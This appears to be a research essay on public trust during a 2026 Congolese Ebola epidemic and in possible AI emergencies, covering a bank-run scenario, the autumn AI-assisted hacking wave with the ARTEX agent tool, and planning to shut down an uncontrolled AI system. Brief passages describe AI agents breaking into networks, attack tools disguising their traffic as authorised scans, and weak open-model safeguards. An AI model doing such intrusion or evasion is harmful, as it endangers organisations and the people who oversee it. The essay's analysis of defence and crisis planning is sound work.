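Three organisations have surveyed Congolese people about the epidemic. The charity ActionAid published its results in May, in *1 in 3 people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real*. The polling firm GeoPoll had interviewed 1,497 people by mid-August for its *DRC Ebola Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices Survey* (2026). The most alarming result came in October, from a survey by the International Rescue Committee.

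| Survey | Place | Respondents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActionAid, May | Three health zones in Ituri | Not given | 64% thought Ebola was real and had no spiritual or mystical cause |
| GeoPoll, August | All 26 provinces | 1,497 | 74% would take a vaccine, and 88% would accept a trained burial team |
| IRC, October | Three health zones | 80 | 85% said mistrust of responders would keep them from care |

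Nearly all of the 80 people the IRC surveyed had heard of Ebola. *IRC finds 85% mistrust Ebola care in Drc* (Powell, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said their trust in health authorities and responders had fallen since the outbreak began, and that 45% named burials as the biggest source of tension. If the IRC picked its respondents at random, the margin of error on the 85% who mistrusted Ebola care would be about eight points, which would still leave a large majority. It is less certain that the respondents resemble their neighbours, or that those who reported mistrust would stay at home with a high fever.

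Where people die gives a better idea of what they do. Powell cites WHO figures that put 86% of North Kivu's Ebola deaths in the community rather than in treatment centres. In early 2019, during the previous epidemic, about 40% of deaths were outside medical centres. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) gives a lower but still high share for the latest day, with 16 of the 27 deaths North Kivu recorded on 1 December occurring in the community. Not all of these deaths are due to mistrust, since some people live far from a centre or can't travel safely, and others may not have known that they had Ebola.

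ActionAid's headline overstates its data. The 36% who did not fit the description in the table include people who thought Ebola was real but had a spiritual cause, and perhaps people who were unsure. In the release, ActionAid doesn't report how many people it surveyed or how it chose them. The survey reasonably supports the conclusion that denial was common in parts of Ituri eleven days after the declaration, but not that a third of the province denied the disease.

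GeoPoll's respondents seem much more cooperative, but they came from the whole country, so most presumably lived far from the epidemic. The survey was also in French, which leaves out many people with little schooling. A gap between this national sample and 80 people in the affected zones is unsurprising, since even the two polls of North Kivu in 2018 differed by about 20 points on vaccination.

In a GeoPoll survey, 28% of respondents thought Ebola came from a laboratory, and 88% said they would accept a trained burial team. These add up to 116%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 16% held both views. That is more than half of those who believed in a laboratory origin. People can believe a conspiracy theory about a disease and still be willing to let a trained team bury a relative, at least when answering a survey.

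Distrust also varies within Congo. Kasai province had a small Ebola outbreak in 2025, with 53 confirmed cases in two months. Afterwards, the Community Trust Index's *Democratic Republic of Congo* recorded very high trust in the Red Cross, and higher scores where people had taken part in the response. But the outbreak ended before people had much time to become angry about it, and the index covered only one organisation.

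### Attacks, burials and contact tracing

In June, a crowd at a cemetery in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, tried to open the coffin of someone who had died of Ebola. A rumour had spread in the city and online that the coffin was empty. Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, one of four Red Cross volunteers injured there, said people beat him with shovels and machetes. Some in the crowd told the volunteers that Ebola did not exist, and others thought the team had come to make money.

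Silva and Mwai (2026), in *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde*, describe this as one of 12 cases of resistance that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, had identified by 11 July. The team confirmed seven from footage on social media. The 12 cases include attacks on treatment centres, assaults on health workers and attempts to stop safe burials. Silva and Mwai think the true number is higher because some incidents in remote areas go unreported.

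*What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026), a briefing by Insecurity Insight, which tracks violence against aid workers, lists six attacks between 15 and 20 June alone. In one, residents of Beni stoned and beat two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead person's home, reportedly accusing them of inventing the disease for gain. Armed groups also kidnapped five response workers that week, possibly for reasons unrelated to beliefs about Ebola, so counting every attack as a result of mistrust could exaggerate its effect.

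Some attacks directly helped the virus spread. Arsonists attacked treatment facilities in Rwampara and Mongbwalu in the first days after the declaration, and confirmed and suspected patients then fled into the surrounding community, according to Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Ebola Response* (2026).

Mistrust probably did more harm by hindering contact tracing. Two women died of Ebola on 31 May and 1 June in Kpangba, a camp of about 30,000 displaced people in Ituri. Al Mayadeen's *DRC Displacement Camps Struggle to Contain Ebola Outbreak* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that distrust of the government and aid workers made tracing there nearly impossible.

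The IRC reported that health workers were tracing only 20% of contacts across the epidemic at the start of June. In the eight weeks to 2 December, WHO put weekly follow-up at 79% to 84%. That is a large improvement, but health workers still miss three to four times as many known contacts as they would if they met the 95% target. WHO gives fear among communities as one reason, along with insecurity, displacement, poor phone coverage and a shortage of transport and other resources.

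The follow-up rate also misses some of the damage because it covers only contacts whom health workers have listed. If a patient hides the names of three relatives, their absence from the list does not lower the rate and can even raise it. The share of new patients who were already on a contact list when they fell ill would be more revealing.

### The part AI played

There seems to be no documented case in this epidemic of an AI-made fake that set off an attack, stopped a burial or kept patients away from care. The fullest account of AI's role is *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), written for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. On 17 May, the day WHO declared the emergency, AI-powered conspiracy channels were among the accounts claiming that Ebola came from a laboratory, that someone had planned the outbreak or that the authorities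 were hiding a cure. All the accounts seemed to be American and aimed mainly at Americans, and none of their posts got many views.

A South African firm hired for the study also analysed about 30,000 X posts on the outbreak. In May, health authorities and established news outlets dominated that discussion, mostly with factual information. False claims were much more common in the comments under international broadcasters' videos and posts.

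Ange Adihe Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking site Balobaki Check, heard miners near the outbreak describe Ebola as a disease brought by a ghost coffin, or as a sacrifice a mine manager had made to appease the earth. Kasongo said that in rural areas misinformation starts in conversation and reaches social media later. By 25 May, popular TikTok videos in French were claiming that President Félix Tshisekedi had ordered a virologist to create the disease.

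People could also spread denial online without special technology. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, carried an AFP report about a video in which a woman who said she was in Congo claimed there was no Ebola there. More than 41,000 people liked the video on X.

The absence of recorded AI fakes is only moderate evidence that there were few. Insecurity Insight studied only public posts, although it thinks footage of attacks often circulates in private WhatsApp groups before it reaches X. A rumour written with a chatbot also looks like any other rumour. Insecurity Insight's monitoring is weakest near the epidemic, since 885 of the 1,547 posts in its June briefing came from Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, and only 146 from North Kivu.

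Even so, people burned treatment facilities within about a week of the declaration, over suspicions that had also been familiar in the previous epidemic. Distrust can seriously harm a response without AI, but AI could make it worse, especially by illustrating a rumour people already believe. A fake video of an empty coffin, for example, would have reinforced the suspicions of the crowd in Bunia.

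### Conflict, money and the missing vaccine

Mistrust was already widespread in North Kivu in 2018, and there is no good evidence that it was much worse when the 2026 epidemic began. Yet the 2018 epidemic took about two years to reach a total that the 2026 one nearly matched in ten weeks, so mistrust can't explain most of the difference in speed.

The same amount of mistrust probably leads to more deaths in this epidemic than in the 2018–2020 one, because there is no vaccine. In the earlier epidemic, health workers could vaccinate the people around a patient, which protected contacts who later refused to stay at home. Now they have to rely on isolation, tracing and safe burial, so the response depends almost entirely on voluntary cooperation. Silva and Mwai report that a trial of two possible treatments had begun by July but could take months. Mistrust would have reduced the benefit of a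 vaccine too, since only about 63% of people surveyed in Beni and Butembo in 2018 were willing to take one.

War and displacement also slowed the response. Mercy Corps temporarily suspended its in-person work after an incident in one health zone in mid-July. More than 922,000 people in Ituri have fled their homes, and many live in crowded camps. Mercy Corps (2026) interviewed 70 community leaders, health workers and camp representatives in seven displacement sites between 19 June and 5 July, and reports that shortages of water, sanitation and aid were hampering prevention. It notes that the interviews don't represent all displaced people, but families without soap or clean water can't follow hygiene advice even if they trust the person giving it.

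The response was short of money from the beginning. PolitiFact reports that the United States had not fully restored its earlier funding and that many US government specialists in dangerous outbreaks had lost their jobs. WHO released $500,000 and Africa's main public health agency mobilised $2 million, a small fraction of what the response urgently needed. In October, the IRC's director for Congo was still saying that the response could not keep up. *The Ebola crisis is far outpacing the response, Congo's IRC director says* (Mohammad, Summers and Woods, 2026) lists missing data, budget cuts and a fearful community as the obstacles.

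The differences between provinces don't show how much each cause matters. In July, according to the International Rescue Committee, 56% of confirmed patients in North Kivu had died, compared with 39.9% in Ituri. Contact follow-up is also worst in North Kivu. Patients who distrust treatment centres and arrive late would produce this pattern, but so would fighting that keeps patients from travelling. The recorded death rate also rises, without any more deaths, if people with mild cases hide and recover at home.

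The causes also reinforce one another. Insecurity Insight found repeated complaints online that frontline health workers had gone five to six months without pay. When staff go unpaid, they do worse work, and people have a reason to believe that somebody is stealing the Ebola money. It seems that late detection and the lack of a vaccine let the epidemic grow quickly, while mistrust, war and a shortage of money have kept health workers from controlling it.

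### History or misinformation

Health agencies often describe the resistance as a misinformation problem. WHO linked the early attacks on treatment centres to misinformation campaigns on social media, according to UN News' *Some question if Ebola is real* (2026). In June, the government launched an online campaign against the growing mistrust, and allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo As Misinformation Hampers Response* (2026) reports WHO's view that false claims were making the outbreak harder to contain. Health teams told Kahondwa (2026, *In the DRC fighting Ebola means fighting rumours*) that mistrust fuelled by misinformation was endangering their search for patients and contacts.

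Many social scientists think this description mistakes a symptom for the cause. SSHAP (2026), a network that advises aid agencies on the social side of emergencies, traces mistrust to scarcity, violence and responders' behavior, and argues for cooperation rather than coercion. Park and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their study of this outbreak. DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026) cites the historian Gregg Mitman on the medical history behind the distrust, but also argues that social media amplify the grievances that make false claims believable.

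How the problem is described affects what officials do. If false posts are the problem, the remedy is to correct or remove them, but if people distrust the response because of how the state and outsiders have treated them, the remedy is to change how the response works. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *DR Congo: Engage Communities in Ebola Response*, urged the government to make one such change by limiting the role of security forces.

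Much of the evidence favours the historical view. Katie Thomas-Canfield, who directs the IRC's Ebola response, told reporters, "People understand Ebola. That is not why they are rejecting the response". She blamed a slow start, messages that covered only Ebola while people had other urgent needs, and too little involvement of young people and community groups. In Monrovia in 2014, distrustful people also knew as much about the disease as trusting ones.

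Online comments show a similar pattern. Insecurity Insight estimates that only 2% to 6% of comments between mid-May and late June contained an explicitly harmful or misleading claim, such as that Ebola was a bioweapon. The estimate comes from counting keywords, which misses sarcasm and hints, so the true share is higher. Still, commenters were much angrier about money. On 19 June, a government spokesperson posted about a health organisation's warning of "dangerous gaps" in the response, which the government had called alarmist. The replies were overwhelmingly hostile to the government, and many accused it of corruption.

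But the agencies are right that individual falsehoods have consequences of their own. Most people in Bunia had presumably lived through the same history, but a crowd attacked that burial team because of a story about the coffin. Rumours can also direct anger at new targets. A Mercy Corps field analysis, which Insecurity Insight summarises, recorded rumours in four places in Ituri that blamed the Hema or Nande communities for spreading the disease. Ituri has a long history of ethnic violence, so such a rumour could get people killed even if it didn't change anyone's view of health workers.

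History seems to explain why so many people were ready to believe the worst, and rumours help to explain where and when they acted on it. The evidence for organised campaigns is weaker. Insecurity Insight found that the harmful comments in June were scattered and uncoordinated, although a small network of accounts did spread claims about attacks. Some of the distrust was also warranted, because unpaid nurses were evidence for people who doubted that the government was spending the money honestly, even if they were wrong about the virus.

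### Radio, community workers and rumour bulletins

Local radio stations worked hard to answer rumours. In Bunia, the journalist Vérité Johnson started a programme about them on Radio Télévision Mont Bleu. *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (Kabumba and Adetayo, 2026) describes the programme as vital in winning over some sceptical residents. Insecurity Insight examined 508 clips from six stations for the week of 15 to 22 June and found that false claims appeared on air only when hosts, doctors, clergy or survivors raised them to correct them. One survivor told listeners that she had once thought Ebola did not exist, and another programme took questions about why families should not open a coffin.

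The subjects of the broadcasts changed as the rumours did. Early programmes mostly answered talk of witchcraft and curses, and by late June they were answering claims that organisations had invented the disease for money. But presenters said almost nothing about embezzlement or unpaid staff, the complaints about the government that dominated social media.

Nobody has measured whether the broadcasts changed what listeners did. Radio stations repeatedly reported that people in Mongbwalu and Mambasa had begun seeking care voluntarily after weeks of resistance. These reports are encouraging, but the stations were themselves trying to persuade people to seek care.

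Community health workers had a more direct role, answering rumours and helping people report suspected cases earlier, according to VillageReach's *To Stop Ebola, Trust Must Move as Fast as Information* (2026), though the organisation is describing its own field of work. In August the International Rescue Committee was training local leaders and volunteers across Ituri to do the same. Liberia's door-to-door campaign suggests this can work. Work of this kind may have contributed to the rise in contact follow-up from 20% to about 80%, but extra staff and time would also have raised it.

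A lack of money also limited these efforts. A representative of one group in Bunia told Chomachoma (2026), in *Misinformation*, that most funds went to controlling the epidemic, leaving little for the local organisations that explain it to people. Staff at these organisations also faced threats of violence, the representative said. The IRC's October survey suggests that trust had fallen by then among the people it reached, but it can't show what would have happened without the radio programmes and volunteers.

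Officials also had regular WHO bulletins on rumours and public questions in Africa. One of them, the *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026*, noted that talk of an "Ebola business" had become highly visible. It also listed questions about recovered patients as sensitive and in need of a clearer explanation. People had heard that the disease had no cure and then that some patients had recovered.

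About three weeks later, Insecurity Insight still found commenters asking what medicine the survivors had received, and one asked why anyone would let people die when a remedy existed. Some patients survive because fluids and other supportive care keep them alive while their bodies fight the virus. Radio stations were already explaining how patients recovered, but the explanations had not reached, or had not convinced, the people asking on social media.

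## An emergency caused by AI itself

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 would have happened without AI, but AI could also cause an emergency. Attackers could use it to break into the computer systems behind hospitals, banks or power grids. Fake reports and videos could start a financial panic. An AI system could do serious harm that its operators couldn't stop.

There is more evidence for some of these dangers than for others. AI-assisted attacks are already happening, and a false rumour that did not involve AI has led bank customers to empty their accounts. No AI system beyond its operators' control has yet caused a large emergency. But in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

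Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a badly specified goal can be enough for an AI system to cause a disaster, even if the system isn't hostile. Police can try to arrest a person who misuses AI, but when a system goes wrong by itself, the first people able to raise the alarm may be the ones who built it.

### Whose trust each step needs

Someone has to detect the problem, convince others that it is real, decide what to do, do it and keep doing it. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) starts breaking into other firms' networks.

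| Step | What has to happen | Whose trust it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | An engineer notices strange activity and reports it | The engineer's trust that managers will not punish the report |
| Convince others | The company alerts the government and other firms | Their trust in the company's evidence |
| Decide | Executives and officials agree to shut the agent down | Trust between them about the danger and the cost |
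| Act | Cloud providers and customers cut the agent off | Their trust that the request is genuine |
| Sustain | Services that used the agent stay off until engineers find the fault | The public's trust that the disruption is necessary |

Ordinary people matter only in the last row, and their trust would not help if the engineer had kept quiet. The other emergencies depend on more people. Stopping a cyberattack can require every organisation that runs the vulnerable software to fix it, and stopping a bank run requires many depositors to leave their money in the bank.

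### A bank run, imagined and real

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute asked 30 experts from industry, academia and government to develop four invented crises. In one, deepfakes blamed a minority for a chemical attack by the far right. In another, the courts could no longer verify evidence, and in a third, a foreign power used its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. The remaining crisis was a British bank run, which Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes roughly as follows:

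1. Hostile states gradually weaken confidence in the banks with exaggerated but plausible reports and armies of trolls.
2. Small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light. Hostile accounts present them as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
4. Banking systems fail under the surge in withdrawals and transfers.
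5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and people take this as proof of a collapse.

A run can ruin a sound bank because banks lend out most of the money people deposit and can't get it all back at once. So even a depositor who believes the bank's reassurances has a reason to withdraw if other depositors seem to doubt them. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason, since an insured customer loses little by waiting. In 2019 Britain insured up to £85,000 per person at each bank. But insurance calms only people who know about it and trust the state to pay promptly.

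The precedent is Metro Bank, a British bank with 1.7 million customers. In January 2019 it disclosed an accounting error, and by May its shares had fallen 70%, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019). A WhatsApp message then told anyone with an account or safety deposit box there to empty it because the bank was facing "a lot of financial difficulties". Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank's PR fire* describes how the story grew into a claim that the bank would not open the following Monday. On the Saturday, customers queued out of the door of its branch in Harrow, north-west London, and Business Insider reported that dozens demanded their money and valuables.

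The bank was solvent and still profitable, but its quarterly profit had fallen from £10 million to £6.9 million and it was trying to raise £350 million from investors (MoneySavingExpert, 2019). As in Pakistan, people believed a false rumour partly because of real events. The rumour did not depend on AI, and because it spread in private encrypted chats, the bank could not easily see or reply to it.

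AI might make such a rumour more convincing. The campaign group Say No to Disinfo showed AI-generated material of this kind to British bank customers. Afterwards, a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27% "somewhat likely", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). These figures are probably far too high as a forecast. A third of Metro Bank's customers would be more than 560,000 people, but the reports from 2019 describe queues at some branches. Many of those customers never saw the rumour, whereas everyone in the survey had to look at the material. Survey respondents can also say they would move their money without having to do it. The queues may understate the response in 2019, though, since some customers may have moved money by phone.

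Mobile banking lets people withdraw their money in seconds, without a queue to discourage them. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated depositors, some of them played by language models, in a scenario based on the American bank failures of 2023. In the simulation, more contact between depositors made withdrawals faster and more likely, even when the bank's finances stayed the same. The risk of failure spreading between banks jumped once about a tenth of the alarm at one bank reached customers of another. The exact threshold is specific to the model, but a sudden jump like this would mean that several small rumours could pass harmlessly before a slightly larger one caused a run. Past runs have shrunk economies even when the banks were sound and well capitalised.

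### How far to trust a scenario

Participants in the exercise mapped how citizens, hostile actors, governments and technology platforms would affect one another, then added possible interventions to see where they might interrupt the crisis. This is a good way to find weaknesses that no single organisation would notice, such as a Treasury rescue that makes the panic worse.

The scenario can't show how likely the crisis is. Seger argues that each step has real precedents, which is true, but the steps also have to happen together. If each of the five had an even chance given the ones before it, the sequence would have about a 3% chance. Seger says the scenario hasn't happened yet only because the right factors have not aligned, but one could say that of almost any disaster. The experts were also looking for crises in which bad information plays a central part, so the exercise can't show that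 information matters more than, say, a bank's reserves.

Seger also says that similar exercises correctly anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. The earlier report, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), came out in October 2020, months into the pandemic. Its workshops may have taken place earlier, but judging the method would also require counting the scenarios that never came true.

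The same seven areas for action emerged from all four crises:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- proof of where content and data come from, such as digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of the risks from advanced AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government planning that covers information failures as well as physical ones

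These measures would work at very different speeds. Rebuilding local newspapers could take a decade, but a bank run may last a weekend, so only measures already in place would help. A digital signature could prove that a message came from the bank, but it would not have persuaded customers in Harrow, who doubted the bank itself. In a run, I expect the platform protocols and government planning to matter most, along with deposit insurance, which is missing from the list.

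### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted hacking is a real case to compare with the invented ones. Much of it involved ARTEX, a free tool built for testing an organisation's own defences. An operator gives such a tool a goal, and the AI divides it into steps, runs the software for each, reads the results and chooses what to do next. It often does this against many targets at once. The table lists the warnings and attacks, mainly as reported in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) and Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

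| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI could transform hacking within months |
| July | ARTEX comes out |
| August | Earliest malicious use of ARTEX that the FBI has traced |
| 8 October | ARTEX disappears from the code-sharing site GitHub after reports of abuse |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX |
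| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| Week of 30 November | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it has responded to "numerous" incidents |
| 5 December | The FBI warns about the whole class of tools |

The June warning came before the attacks, but detecting the attacks took longer. The FBI's first alert came about three months after the earliest misuse it found. On 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing, but they suggest a large change can be under way for weeks before the best-informed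 agencies can describe it.

The attackers moved much faster. Microsoft said a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases had gained high-level access in under three hours. In another campaign, Chinese hackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent, given very simple instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

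The NCSC's warning and the FBI's latest one are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect, but organisations clearly responded to earlier ones. Software makers issued patches at record rates after the June alert, and the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Some organisations already believe the warnings but can't get help. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some security firms lack the staff to take on new customers, although others disagree that the problem is widespread.

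Many organisations had nevertheless left themselves exposed. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place. Underspending and neglect seem to explain this better than disbelief, just as forgetting explained more of the failures to boil water in Gideon than disbelief did.

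Removing ARTEX from GitHub did little to contain it, because copies had spread beyond anyone's control. Of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels that researchers found exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and defenders rather than attackers.

### The November outages

Acting on the warnings also caused problems. In mid-November, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed for days, American flights stopped for hours, and banks and the National Security Agency's classified network had outages. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that lawmakers in both parties and many members of the public feared officials were hiding a foreign attack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that it was "not an orchestrated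 attack by a foreign malign actor", and the FBI's deputy director said agents had found no sign of one.

Officials blamed old systems and a rush of updates. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that Wall Street and NSA sources had told Congress the same. A congressional official said organisations had tried to install more patches at once than their systems could handle. If so, the response failed partly because organisations believed the warnings and all acted on them at the same time. Coordination might have helped, but more trust would not have. The homeland security secretary promised to ask companies for more notice of large patches.

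The public had no way to check the explanation, because a failed update and an attack can look identical from outside. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident, which was slight evidence of an attack. Reports from banks support the officials' explanation, so trusting them was probably warranted, but people who had watched officials warn of AI attacks and then rule one out had an understandable reason to hesitate.

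### Comparison with a pandemic

An epidemic eventually becomes visible because sick people fill hospitals, and laboratories in many countries can test the same virus. An AI emergency may leave no such evidence. If a company's system misbehaves, perhaps only that company can read the records of what happened, so everyone else has to rely on its account.

The company may also have reasons to distort that account. Reporting a dangerous fault could bring lawsuits, new rules and a fall in its share price. Exaggerating one could advertise how powerful its systems are or justify restrictions that hurt smaller rivals. Officials would therefore have reason to doubt the company's reassurances as well as its warnings, and in the first hours they might have no other information.

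Warning channels could fail too. During the November outages, many organisations lost the email and meeting software they would have used to coordinate a response, although nobody had attacked it. An attacker could also forge the warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI has found hackers' tools may label their own traffic "authorized" or "security-scan".

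Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that a society needs more reliable information as the risks it faces grow. On this view, the response to an AI emergency could fall short even if trust never declined, because people would need to agree faster than before.

But an AI emergency might require far fewer people to cooperate. Controlling Ebola means persuading thousands of frightened families to report illness and give up their dead. If a dangerous system runs only on one company's computers, a handful of people could switch it off, whatever the public thought of them. The epidemic evidence on trust and compliance would then have little bearing, because it measures public trust. Trust between the company, its government and perhaps a rival government would matter much more.

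This advantage disappears once the technology has spread. The NCSC says attackers are combining tools like ARTEX with cheap, capable open models, which people can run on their own computers and no company can recall. Johnson reports that an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in November that the safeguards on some older open models are easy to overcome. Defence then depends on thousands of organisations promptly doing dull maintenance, which is more like a vaccination campaign than a shutdown.

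### Plans and public trust

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The specialists could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They considered AI users and the public most exposed to harm, but gave AI developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for preventing it. If they are right, the public has to trust organisations that would bear only part of the harm if they failed.

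The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies. They also don't mean that the experts expected mass deaths, because the financial threshold is much easier to reach.

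Public trust in the organisations that would manage an AI emergency is already low. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy. That figure is for government in general, and people might still believe a specialist agency about a cyberattack, as the COVID-19 surveys found for health agencies. In 2025 CETaS researchers concluded that trust in the British government and police was too low for official corrections to work alone. Milmo and Halliday (2025) report in *Community leaders 'can help debunk false claims' after attacks* that Sam Stockwell, one of the researchers, recommended getting sources with no government ties to share the same facts. Monrovia's volunteers did something similar for the health ministry, but neighbours can vouch for a burial team more easily than for a claim about software.

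Planning for AI emergencies is at an early stage. In February 2026, a CETaS report urged the British government to adopt an AI crisis response strategy to counter AI-enabled disinformation after events such as terrorist attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). This could help with a panic caused by fakes, but an AI system that its operators could not control would need different arrangements, including agreement in advance on who can order a shutdown and what evidence they need.

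The FBI applies this idea on a small scale in its advice on cyberattacks. It tells organisations to let software cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected systems immediately, and to have staff review those actions afterwards. This avoids having to convince a manager first when an intruder needs less than three hours. Trust still matters, but people can establish it beforehand, while there is time to test the software and argue about its mistakes.

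The FBI recommends the opposite for payments, which it says a person should approve. Human approval protects against a hijacked AI agent but not necessarily against a deepfake. The employee in Hong Kong who sent money to fraudsters after a fake video meeting did approve the payment, but needed another way to confirm who was asking for it.

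## An estimate of how much response could be lost

Researchers have measured the effects of trust in so many ways that their results can't simply be added up. The table compares the cases with a numerical estimate and gives, for each, the most likely explanation other than trust and whether AI played any part.

| Case | Trust in | Study design | Size of effect | Main rival cause | AI involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
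| Monrovia (Blair and colleagues) | Government, health ministry | One survey | Compliance 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher per standard deviation of trust | Respondents eager to please | No |
| Sierra Leone (Christensen and colleagues) | Local clinics | Randomised programmes | About a third more reports of suspected Ebola, leaving out confirmed cases | A habit of using the clinic | No |
| 177 countries (Bollyky and colleagues) | Government | Comparison of countries | 12.9% fewer infections if low-trust countries matched Denmark | How well a country is run | No |
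| 177 countries (Bollyky and colleagues) | Other people | Comparison of countries | 40.3% fewer infections if low-trust countries matched Denmark | Inequality and corruption together | No |
| European regions (Bargain and Aminjonov) | Politicians | Before and after lockdown | 0.7 to 2.0 points fewer visits per standard deviation of trust | Jobs that people can do from home | No |
| Pakistan (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann) | Vaccinators (not measured) | Before and after a scandal | 12% to 20% fewer children vaccinated per standard deviation of Islamist support | Taliban propaganda | No |
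| Philippines (Larson and colleagues) | Vaccines | Two surveys | 61-point fall in those strongly agreeing that vaccines are safe | A political row | No |
| Hurricane Irma (Long and colleagues) | Storm warnings (not measured) | Phone locations before and after a broadcast | 11-point gap in evacuation between parties | Another event that week | No |
| Congo, 2026 (Powell) | Ebola responders | Survey of 80 people | Half said their trust had fallen | War and lack of money | No documented role |
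| Newspaper quiz (Campante and colleagues) | News sources | Randomised experiment | Trust 0.09 standard deviations lower | Embarrassment at failing a hard quiz | Yes |
| Fake bridge collapse, United States (Ahmed and colleagues) | Government | Randomised experiment | Trust 0.24 standard deviations lower | The bad news itself | Yes |

### Which effects carry over to AI

Only the newspaper quiz and the fake bridge collapse can show how far AI lowers trust. The scandals in Pakistan and the Philippines can't, because they followed true news of a deception and of a medical risk, and general doubt about online pictures is a much weaker reason to turn a vaccinator away. The scandals would be a better guide to the effect of one very successful hoax, such as a forged document that convinced a country its health agency had hidden deaths.

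The cases without AI can help show how people behave after trust has fallen. Someone who has stopped trusting the health ministry probably behaves much the same whether a war, a scandal or a deepfake caused the distrust. Applying these cases to AI assumes that it lowers the same kind of trust, which nobody has shown. Readers who rate a newspaper lower after a quiz may trust the health ministry as much as before.

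The figures for interpersonal trust shouldn't carry over at all, because they concern a different attitude and other studies find the opposite effect. *Coronagraben in Switzerland* finds that during the national lockdown, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by 7 percentage points less in cantons with high interpersonal trust than in the rest. Its explanation is that people who expect others to behave responsibly see less danger in going out. *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries in which more trust in government was associated with fewer deaths, but more trust in society was associated with more deaths.

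### The formula and its units

Putting numbers into the formula for the chain from AI to harm requires a unit for each term:

$$H = \Delta T \times c \times d$$

- $\Delta T$ is the fall in trust that AI causes, in percentage points of the population who trust whoever gives the guidance.
- $c$ is the compliance lost for each point of trust, in percentage points.
- $d$ is the increase in infections or deaths, in per cent, for each point of compliance lost.
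- $H$ is the total increase in infections or deaths, in per cent.

The formula assumes that the guidance is sound, and it leaves out forged orders that people obey because they trust the supposed sender.

### How large a fall in trust to assume

Experiments measure falls in trust using standard deviations, which need converting into percentage points. If half of a population trusts an institution, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no measure of trust is 50 points, so a fall of 0.1 standard deviations is about 5 points.

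On this conversion, the quiz lowered trust in news sources overall by nearly 5 points, and trust in Germany's public broadcasters, the closest thing in the experiment to a public institution, by about 2.5. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the fall, because readers in the control group who found their quiz hard trusted the newspaper about as much as those who found it easy, although difficulty wasn't randomly assigned.

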